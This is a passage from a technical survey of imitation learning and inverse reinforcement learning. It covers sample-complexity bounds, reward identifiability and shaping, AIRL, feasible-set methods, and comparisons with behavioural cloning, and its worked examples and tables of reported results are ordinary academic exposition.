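Two experiments directly tested the effect of the reward class's size. In the first, an agent had 20 steps to reach the rewarding corner of a 9-by-9 grid, and 35 percent of its moves went in a wrong direction. Li and colleagues divided the grid into square blocks and gave all cells in a block the same reward. With blocks of side 1, 2, 3 and 4, the reward had 81, 25, 9 and 9 free values. From a single demonstration, the learner with 81 values did about as well as cloning, while learners with larger blocks did much better, approaching the best possible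 score.

The result agrees with the theory but does not test MB-AIL. The learner was a simple Q-learning program that gave a reward of 1 to whatever the expert had done and 0 to everything else. Larger blocks extend this reward to neighbouring cells that the expert never visited, so the learner may have benefited from this generalisation as well as from having fewer values to estimate.

The second experiment varied the sizes of the reward and policy networks in MB-AIL. With two hidden layers of 256 units in the reward network, the learner scored 4,170. Halving the width gave 4,110, and removing a layer gave 4,125. Shrinking the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced the score to 705. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward class can be much smaller than the policy class. They didn't try a larger reward network and used only one amount of data, so the results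 cannot show that a larger class needs more demonstrations.

### Faster rates from two penalties

Except for deterministic experts or low variances, all these methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that order $1/\varepsilon$ of both demonstrations and trial episodes is enough, even for an expert who acts at random, if the objective includes two penalties. Their algorithm is called *Dually Regularized AIL*. Its objective is

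$$\max_r\min_\pi\ V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\pi)-\tau\big[D(\pi_E)-D(\pi)\big]-\frac\alpha2\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r_h^2]+(1-\omega)\,\mathbb E_\pi[r_h^2]\Big].$$

Here $D(\pi)$ is the total KL divergence of $\pi$ from a fixed reference policy, such as a cloned one, and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. The first penalty keeps the learner close to the reference policy. The second keeps rewards small on the state-action pairs that the expert and the learner visit, and $\omega$ sets the balance between the expert's pairs and the learner's. With $\omega=\frac12$, the second penalty is the one used in LS-IQ.

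Both penalties add curvature, which makes small errors matter less. Suppose the expert takes each of two actions half the time, and the rewards are $wf$ with $|w|\le1$, where $f$ is 1 on the first action and $-1$ on the second. If a learner copies the action frequencies in 100 demonstrations, its average $f$ is typically off by $x=0.1$. Without a penalty, the worst reward has $w=1$ and the gap is 0.1. With $\alpha=1$, the opponent maximises $wx-w^2/2$, so the gap is $x^2/2=0.005$. With 10,000 demonstrations, $x$ is typically 0.01, so the gap falls by a factor of 10 without the penalty and by a factor of 100 with it.

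A similar argument applies to the policy, because the KL penalty gives the learner's objective a smooth peak. Near the peak, an error of size $b$ in the estimated values lowers the objective only by order $b^2/\tau$. If the error in round $k$ is $1/\sqrt k$, the errors over 10,000 rounds add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10. The average loss over $K$ rounds therefore falls almost as fast as $1/K$, rather than $1/\sqrt K$.

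In the full proof, the learner compares rewards using the same demonstrations in every round, so its choices depend on the sampling errors. The sampling error in comparing two rewards that differ by $\Delta$ scales roughly as $\Delta/\sqrt N$. The penalty's curvature contributes about $-\alpha\Delta^2/2$, and their sum is at most $1/(2\alpha N)$. A covering argument extends this bound to all pairs of rewards. For fixed penalties, the learner needs on the order of $H\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. The number of trial episodes also depends on the reward class, through the logarithm of its size and its eluder dimension.

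These rates are for the penalised gap, and converting them to the ordinary imitation gap removes the advantage. In the two-action example, an ordinary gap of 0.01 corresponds to a penalised gap of 0.00005, which again takes about 10,000 demonstrations. More generally, if the penalised objective is solved to within $\varepsilon$, the definitions imply that

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E)-V_{r^*}(\bar\pi)\le\varepsilon+\frac{\alpha H}{2}+\tau D(\pi_E).$$

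With $H=20$, $\alpha=\tau=1$, four actions, a deterministic expert and a uniform reference policy, the last two terms total about 38, while the largest possible gap is 40. Making the second term as small as $\varepsilon$ requires $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon/H$. The number of demonstrations contains a factor of $1/\alpha$, so it becomes $H^2\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for OPT-AIL. Shrinking $\tau$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$ also returns the number of trial episodes to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. A reference policy close to the expert lessens this problem by making $D(\pi_E)$ small.

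With fixed penalties, some of the difference remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the expert in the two-action example takes the first action 90 percent of the time and the reference policy is uniform. With $\alpha=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the exact solution takes that action about 86 percent of the time.

### Assumptions that networks may not meet

A larger reward network is more likely to be able to represent the true reward, but using one does not make the theorems' other assumptions easier to satisfy.

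OPT-AIL and Dually Regularized AIL require *Bellman completeness*, which means that for any function in the value class and any reward in the reward class, the function that gives the resulting target value of every action must also be in the value class. Each new reward adds targets that the value class must contain. Enlarging the value network does not guarantee completeness, because each added function also produces further targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues mention newer reinforcement learning techniques that avoid this condition, but leave their use in imitation to future work. MB-AIL does not need completeness, but its model class must contain the true transition probabilities.

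The eluder coefficient or dimension is known to be low for finite and linear problems and some broader families. None of the three papers shows that it is low for the networks in its experiments or for those in common use. If it is not low, the bounds on the number of trial episodes may be too large to be informative.

The theorems also assume optimisers that are not available for neural networks. Gradient steps are a no-regret rule when the losses and the reward class are convex, and Dually Regularized AIL assumes a convex reward class. For nonconvex classes, Xu, Zhang and colleagues point to a method that adds random perturbations, but it has to solve a nonconvex problem almost exactly in every round. Their theorem accounts for imperfect optimisation by adding the remaining errors to the imitation gap, but nobody has bounded these errors for the single gradient steps that the practical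 algorithm takes.

To test what happens when one assumption fails, Li and colleagues picked some cells at random in the grid task and made the learner's updates treat any move into them as a return to the starting corner. Performance stayed high with few such cells and fell as their number grew.

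## What a larger class does to the recovered cost, 2017–2026

The guarantees so far concern the learner's policy in the environment where it trained. A designer may also want the cost function itself, perhaps to retrain a robot after its body or surroundings change, or to find out what a driver was trying to achieve. A learner can imitate well without learning a cost that can be reused. In the tests of guided cost learning, for example, the pouring robot did much worse when it reused its learned cost at a new position.

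### More costs fit the same behaviour

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two buttons. The left button leads to room L and the right button to room R. Crossing room R costs 1, everything else costs 0, and there is no discounting. The expert presses the left button.

If the class contains only costs that depend on the state, this behaviour implies that $c(L)\le c(R)$. If the class also allows a separate cost for each button, it implies only that

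$$c(\text{left})+c(L)\le c(\text{right})+c(R).$$

One of the extra solutions puts a cost of 1 on the right button and 0 elsewhere. The two routes still have total costs of 0 and 1. But if an electrician swaps the wires so that the left button leads to room R, a robot minimizing this cost still presses left and incurs a true cost of 1. A robot minimizing the true cost would press right and incur none.

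This is an example of *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the cost of every transition leaves the optimal policy unchanged, for any function $\Phi$ of the state (recounted in Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Here $\Phi$ is 1 in room R and 0 elsewhere, which moves the cost from the room to the button. If the learner does not know the transitions, only additions of this form are certain to preserve the optimal policy.

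Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe the full set of solutions for an expert who maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times entropy. The rewards that explain the policy $\pi_E$ are exactly

$$r_f(s,a)=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')],$$

where $f$ can be any function of the state. On a grid with 100 states and four actions, a reward has 400 values, and perfect knowledge of the expert's policy still leaves 100 of them free. Belomestny and colleagues select one solution with a least-squares rule and bound the error in estimating it from finite data. The guarantee is for that particular solution, which may not be the expert's true reward.

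### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

GAIL allows every cost function but does not give the designer a usable one. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The cost $\log D$ is then $-0.69$ for every state and action, so every policy is optimal if all episodes have the same length.

Fu and colleagues' method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), keeps GAIL's training loop but builds the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator. In terms of rewards, and with $D$ now the probability that a transition came from the expert, the discriminator is

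$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The learner can already compute $\pi(a\mid s)$, so it trains only the networks $g$ and $h$. It then improves its policy with the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi$, so this step is ordinary reinforcement learning on $f$ with an entropy bonus.

At the end of training, $D$ is again one half everywhere, but this now means $e^f$ equals the expert's action probability. In the three-action example, an unrestricted $f$ would end at the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a longer task, these logarithms are the expert's advantages. They already include the long-run consequences of each action, so they are a shaped reward, like the cost on the right button.

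This is why $g$ depends only on the state. The other network, $h$, can absorb the shaping, which leaves $g$ free to represent the reward itself. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, under three conditions:

- Transitions are deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the state.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

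A chessboard illustrates why the links matter. If every move goes one square up, down, left or right, squares are linked only to others of the same colour. Shaping with one potential for white squares and another for black then changes the reward by a constant on each colour, so the reward still depends only on the state. The learner cannot detect this change from the expert's moves, and may wait on the wrong colour if a new environment lets it stand still.

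In a test with 16 states and random transitions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transitions. When the learned reward also depended on the action, a policy trained on it was only slightly better than random under the new transitions.

Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs. The trajectory-based method, which is related to guided cost learning, uses a discriminator that evaluates whole trajectories.

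| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-based method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-based method, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, reused unchanged | −58.8 |

The AIRL ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, while the others failed to move forward. Its score was only 41 percent of that achieved with the true reward. In a second test, with the wall moved to the other side of a small maze, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently.

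The smaller class, state-only rewards, made imitation worse in the original environments. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811. On the normal ant, AIRL scored 1,239 and 1,089 respectively. A state-only reward cannot represent a penalty on large actions, for example, so AIRL's guarantee excludes many tasks that GAIL can handle.

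### Recovering every reward that fits

A learner can try to estimate the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, instead of choosing one reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed this formulation in 2021. It postpones the choice among solutions, so researchers can study how much data the problem itself requires.

On finite sets of states, it requires a lot. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the learner asks about. They prove that, in the worst case, estimating the feasible set to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ takes at least on the order of

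$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(|S|+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

samples. Asking about every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. For 81 states, four actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 218 million samples. The number of states appears squared because the learner has to estimate $|S||A|$ distributions, each over $|S|$ possible next states. Ten times as many states therefore require about a hundred times as many samples.

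Linear structure removes the dependence on the number of states for imitation, as in BRIG's bounds, but not for the feasible set. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies the same kind of linear problem, with $d$ known features. Even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query the expert's action in any state, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of states. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, order $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, however many states there are. The difficulty is therefore in learning the expert's actions, because an unqueried state may add a constraint that changes the set.

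Even with perfect data, the feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them all. With linear rewards, the set can also be too small, containing only the zero reward if no weighting of the features separates the expert's actions from the alternatives.

### Scoring rewards one at a time

Lazzati and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test for membership with a score. The *non-compatibility* of a reward is how far the expert falls short of the best possible total under it:

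$$\bar{\mathcal C}(r)=\max_\pi V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_E).$$

Feasible rewards score zero. In Lazzati and colleagues' example, an expert given one choice among a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup takes the muffin.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly preferred | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup strongly preferred | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
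| Soup slightly preferred | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all of the last three rewards, although the second is nearly right. The score distinguishes the second from the third but not from the fourth. A learner that optimises the fourth reward eats the soup, which loses 2 under the true reward. Demonstrations of muffin-eating don't show how cake compares with soup, so Lazzati and colleagues regard this as a limit of the problem itself.

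The CATY-IRL algorithm starts with reward-free exploration, as MB-TAIL does. When someone submits a reward function, CATY-IRL estimates the best possible total reward from the exploration data and the expert's total reward from the demonstrations. It accepts the reward function if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In linear problems, order $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes make every estimated difference accurate to within $\varepsilon$. With $H=20$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 80,000 demonstrations and 320 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

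Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states, a larger class requires more exploration. Scoring one reward takes at least on the order of $H^3|S||A|\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Scoring all rewards replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $|S| + \log(1/\delta)$, which raises the bound for the 81-state example from about 8 million episodes to 218 million. CATY-IRL matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

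The method only evaluates the rewards it is given and does not produce one. Its guarantee for large state spaces also depends on the assumption of linear transitions, which Lazzati and colleagues call too strong for many real applications. They report no experiments.

### Sampling the constraints in continuous spaces

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* returns a single cost, even when states and actions are continuous. It starts from the duality of linear programming. A cost $c$ makes the expert optimal exactly when there is a function $u$ of the state such that

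$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[u(s')]-u(s)\ge0$$

for every state and action, with an average of zero over the expert's occupancy measure. Here $u$ plays the role of the lowest achievable long-run cost: no action does better than $u$, and the expert's actions achieve it.

A constant cost satisfies these conditions, so the method also requires the left-hand side to integrate to 1 over all states and actions, which rules out constants. Three approximations then make the problem solvable:

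1. Write $c$ and $u$ as weighted sums of chosen basis functions, with a limit on the weights.
2. Allow each condition to fail by at most $\varepsilon$, and minimise $\varepsilon$.
3. Check the inequality only at randomly drawn state-action pairs.

The result is an ordinary linear programme with no inner loop. If both conditions hold to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the expert's cost is at most $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ above the optimum under the recovered cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 1.01.

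The drawback is that the class is small again. If the basis functions cannot approximate the true cost and its value function, $\varepsilon$ may stay large however many pairs the learner draws. The number of pairs needed also grows exponentially with the combined dimension of the state and action, because each pair constrains only its neighbourhood. Halving the tolerance for unchecked pairs multiplies the number by about 4 when the state and action are one number each, and by about 2 million for an arm with seven joint angles, seven velocities and seven motor commands.

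A designer can also use a prior guess to choose among costs. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, penalise costs that differ from the guess while looking for a policy that does at least as well as the expert, so the recovered cost depends on how good the guess is. Without the penalty, their method reduces to ordinary apprenticeship learning.

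### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations from a second environment can reduce the ambiguity without shrinking the class. If the expert presses the right button after the electrician swaps the wires, then $c(\text{right})+c(L)\le c(\text{left})+c(R)$. Adding this to the original inequality gives $c(L)\le c(R)$, the same conclusion as the state-only class.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses this idea by fitting one reward to several experts, each in a different environment. The method minimises the total amount by which the experts fall short of optimal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments from a fixed list.

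The algorithm first cycles through the list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes, for each environment, how strongly the optimal policy would respond to small changes in each reward weight. Pure shaping changes produce no response, so an environment provides no information about them. The next demonstration comes from the environment that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest.

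After the initial cycle, the largest loss across the listed environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the bound does not grow with the number of listed environments. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot remove this term.

Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states and five actions, using a separate reward weight for every state-action pair. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, which differed from one another either by similar amounts or by very uneven amounts. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

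| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy cloned in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, so inferring a reward from a large class is no advantage if the demonstrations leave too much of the reward undetermined. Actively choosing the environments for demonstrations helped most when the environments differed unevenly. With 100 random mazes, active choice from the start reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes with no reachable goal, because an expert who wanders at random there reveals that all the reachable squares have the same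 reward.

The guarantee does not cover the best-performing version, which omits initial cycling. It also requires linear rewards, a finite set of states, a known level of randomness in the expert's choices, and an expert who will demonstrate wherever the learner asks. If the expert is worse than assumed, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extend the feasible set to several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far they fall short of the best possible total reward. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

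If one demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, behaves almost optimally and has a small limit, the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward. Kim and colleagues prove that this can also happen when all the demonstrators are poor, as long as each wrong reward puts at least one of them over their limit.

One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked past the others. Under the recovered reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. For maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the figure barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method favours frequent behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal.

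A second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent that a constant score would achieve.

The guarantee requires knowing how bad each demonstrator is, instead of assuming an optimal expert. Setting the limit on a demonstrator's suboptimality too low can exclude the true reward, while setting it too high leaves many wrong rewards in the set. A constant reward always remains in the set, even with correct limits, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be worse. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening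 them while monitoring performance on validation data.

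## Rich cost classes compared with behavioural cloning, 2010–2026

Behavioural cloning doesn't require a cost class, interaction with the environment or planning. Matching an expert under a large class of costs usually requires a lot of interaction, so it is worthwhile only if it makes better use of the demonstrations. The traditional argument for matching is that a cloned policy's losses can grow with the square of the task's length, but work since 2024 has shown that cloning can often avoid this growth. Which method works better now depends more on whether the expert's policy or its reward function belongs to the smaller class.

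### How mistakes compound

A cloned policy can suffer from *compounding error*, in which one mistake takes it to unfamiliar states where it keeps losing reward. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 in states that the expert visited, and that after a single wrong action it loses one unit of reward at that step and every later one. It loses 4.9 units on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, the average losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

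*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) sets out the standard analysis. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward in an episode of $H$ steps, and let $\ell$ be the fraction of steps at which the cloned policy disagrees with the expert along the expert's trajectories. The imitation gap is at most of order $RH\ell$. If the learner picks from a finite class $\Pi$ that contains the expert's policy, $N$ demonstrations reduce $\ell$ to order $\log|\Pi|/N$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $H$, and the bound becomes $H^2\log|\Pi|/N$.

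Neither part of this argument can be improved in general. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the factor $RH$ is unavoidable even in tasks with three states. Longer demonstrations do not necessarily reduce $\ell$, because the steps within a demonstration depend on one another. For example, a learner cannot learn about other rooms from a long recording of a robot in one room.

One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. The best-known algorithm of this kind is DAgger. Let $\mu$ be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$, which is linear in $H$ if the expert can always recover quickly. But the expert must be available during training, whereas most apprenticeship learning methods work from a fixed set of demonstrations.

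### What matching rewards adds

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compared these approaches by asking which functions the learner tries to match. A *moment* here is the expected value of some function of states and actions, and the worst-case gap is the largest mismatch in moments over a class of rewards. The learner can also compare long-run values. Writing $V(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward, two exact formulas give the imitation gap:

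$$\begin{aligned}V(\pi_E)-V(\pi)&=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\sum_t\Big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)\Big]\\&=\mathbb E_{\pi}\sum_t\Big[\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s_t)\,Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,a)-Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

The formula with the learner's values $Q^\pi$ averages over the expert's states, so demonstrations are enough to evaluate it for any candidate $Q$. The formula with the expert's values $Q^{\pi_E}$ averages over the learner's states, so the learner has to visit those states and ask the expert for an action in each. Since the true values are unknown, the learner guards against the worst function in a class. The table shows the guarantees for a remaining mismatch of $\varepsilon$ per step, after rescaling all functions to a similar range.

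| Functions matched | Needs beyond demonstrations | Upper bound on gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Practice | $\varepsilon H$ | $\varepsilon H$ |
| Learner's values | Nothing | $\varepsilon H^2$ | $\varepsilon H^2$ |
| Expert's values | Practice and expert queries | $\varepsilon\mu H$ | $\varepsilon H$ |

Suppose an agent walks along a cliff for 100 steps, and one wrong action leaves it at the bottom for the rest of the episode. A learner that falls with probability 0.05 at the first step spends an average of 5 steps at the bottom. Under a reward function that penalises every step spent there, its mismatch with the expert is 0.05 per step. But along the expert's path, the learner errs only at the first step, so its average error is 0.0005 per step. An optimiser that tolerates a mismatch of 0.05 per step along that path would accept even a learner that always falls at the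 first step.

Avoiding practice can also require a richer class. A class of values for the learner's policies must reflect the transitions and the choices of every policy the learner might use, so it can be far more complex than a class of rewards. These bounds take $\varepsilon$ as given but do not show how many demonstrations each approach needs to reach it.

### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

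Foster and colleagues analysed the version of behavioural cloning that most people already use, which chooses the policy that minimises the sum of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the demonstrations. This is maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories. A natural measure of its error is the *squared Hellinger distance*, $D^2(P,Q)=\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for ones that never overlap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$, where $\Pi$ is the policy class and $N$ is the number of demonstrations.

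For a deterministic expert, three steps turn this into a bound on the gap:

1. If the learner and the expert agree at every step of a trajectory, the learner loses nothing on it. Otherwise it loses at most $R$. The gap is therefore at most $R$ times the probability that they disagree somewhere.
2. Until they first disagree, both policies produce the same states. The probability of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no factor of $H$.
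3. This probability is at most $4D^2$.

The gap is then at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. In the example with 100 steps, the chance of a mistake during the episode is 9.5 percent, so the bound is 9.5, while the loss is 4.9. The horizon matters only if this chance grows with the length of the task. It need not grow if one set of parameters determines the policy at every step, as in most neural networks. If each step has its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to the horizon $H$, and the quadratic growth returns.

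A stochastic expert is harder to imitate. Up to constants, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{R\log N\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_t\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\big(V^{\pi_E}(s_t)-Q^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V^{\pi_E}(s)$ is the expert's expected future reward from state $s$. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its total reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$. If no single choice changes the expected total by more than 1, it is at most $H$, so 100 steps give a variance of at most 100 instead of 10,000.

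Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates for every policy class. For rewards of up to 1 per step, their lower bounds are of order $H/N$ for deterministic experts and $\sqrt{\sigma^2/N}$ for stochastic ones. Both bounds hold with only two candidate policies and two candidate rewards, even if the learner can query the expert. The deterministic bound holds even if the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it also applies to methods that learn a cost.

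The theory assumes that the policy class contains the expert. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at one step in 1,000, the older bound for a 100-step task never falls below the order of 10, however many demonstrations the learner has. Foster and colleagues obtain a bound without the extra factor of $H$, but only by measuring the mismatch more strictly.

In their experiments, the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, which favours cloning. On a simulated walking robot, they varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1. The gap between the expert and the imitator barely depended on length. On the Atari game *Beam Rider*, with 50 to 300 steps, the gap shrank slightly as episodes grew longer, perhaps because each demonstration then contained more data.

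### Comparing the bounds with those for learned rewards

OPT-AIL matched or outperformed behavioural cloning in all of its tests, but its theoretical advantage is narrower. The table shows how many demonstrations each bound requires for a gap of 1 in a 20-step task with rewards of up to 1 per step, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors. Every class has 1,000 members, or 1,000 at each step.

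| Method and expert | Same function at every step | Separate function at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | 138 | 2,760 |
| Cloning, stochastic expert | 2,760 | 55,300 |
| OPT-AIL, any expert | 2,760 | 2,760 |

With classes of equal size, OPT-AIL has a smaller bound than behavioural cloning only when the expert is stochastic and each step has its own policy. OPT-AIL's bound depends on the size of a single step's reward class, whereas cloning has to identify the whole policy, so its bound depends on the sum of the logarithms of the class sizes over all steps.

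The way papers scale rewards can exaggerate the difference. A gap of 1 is 5 percent of the maximum total in this task. If the allowed gap stays at 5 percent of the maximum, the figures in the middle column are the same for a task of 2,000 steps. Papers can therefore describe the same result for a deterministic expert as "linear in the horizon" or "independent of the horizon", depending on whether total rewards grow with the length of the task.

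Li and colleagues proved a bound on demonstrations for MB-AIL that has the same form as the cloning bound, but with a reward class in place of the policy class and a different variance. The variance for MB-AIL includes randomness in the environment, while the variance for cloning includes only the expert's own randomness. In the earlier example of an expert whose total is 0 or 20 with equal probability, the MB-AIL bound was about 830 demonstrations. If that expert is deterministic and only the transitions are random, the cloning bound for 1,000 policies is 138.

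Reward and policy classes typically differ in size, although it is convenient to assume they are equal. A reward for reaching a goal may need only a few parameters, while a policy that reaches it has to encode a route from every starting point. In such a task, the benefit of a smaller reward class can easily outweigh the advantages of cloning listed in the table.

Continuous actions give another reason to prefer rewards. A learner that adds smooth random noise to its actions almost never reproduces a deterministic expert's action exactly, so the Hellinger distance is at its maximum and the bound for cloning is useless. This problem applies to Foster and colleagues' walking robot, because the expert always took the mean of its action distribution while the imitator learned a noisy one.

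Small errors in continuous actions can also grow quickly. If the environment magnifies a deviation by 20 percent per step, an uncorrected error of 0.001 grows to about 9 after 50 steps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that a broad family of offline methods, including cloning, can have errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. The guarantee for matching rewards avoids this growth if the class contains the true reward, because it depends only on the error in estimating the expert's total rewards, plus a bias from any entropy term.

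### When values are simpler than actions

Sometimes an expert's actions depend on details that hardly affect its reward. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, constructed an extreme case. The learner observes a string of $n$ binary digits, and an unknown function $b$ assigns 0 to half of all strings and 1 to the other half. The expert takes action 0 or 1 according to $b$. Actions 0 and 1 are equally good, and only a third action is harmful.

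A policy class that contains every such expert needs a member for every possible $b$. Viano and colleagues prove that the base-2 logarithm of its covering number is at least $2^n-n-1$ for any accuracy finer than one half. For $n=20$, this makes the natural logarithm at least about 727,000. The expert's values only need to separate the harmful action from the other two, so a single two-parameter class fits every expert in the family. The logarithm of that class's covering number is at most 6.8 at an accuracy of 0.1.

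The example shows how different the two classes can be, but the task is easy. Always taking action 0 is optimal for every $b$ and earns 1, while each expert earns only one half. A learner can therefore earn a high reward without decoding the string.

To exploit a small value class, Viano and colleagues designed an algorithm called OVI, which matches the expert's values on the learner's own states. It learns the policy for one time step at a time, starting with the first:

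1. Run the policies already learned for earlier steps, record the states they reach, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Find the function $Q$ in the class that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's.
3. Multiply the learner's probability for each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds, average the resulting policies, and move on to the next time step.

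Working forwards fixes the states for each time step before the learner chooses its actions there. Otherwise, every change to the policy would also change the data for judging it. If the class contains the expert's value function, the number of queries OVI needs is of order

$$\frac{H^5R^4\log|A|\log|\mathcal Q|}{\varepsilon^4},$$

ignoring minor logarithms. It depends on the size of the value class $\mathcal Q$, but not on the size of any policy class. A variant called OVI+ reduces this to $H^3R^2\log|\mathcal Q|/\varepsilon^2$, although it still needs order $1/\varepsilon^4$ practice episodes. With 1,000 value functions, $H=R=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the smaller formula gives 22 million queries, so the result is about which assumptions are sufficient rather than about practical sample sizes.

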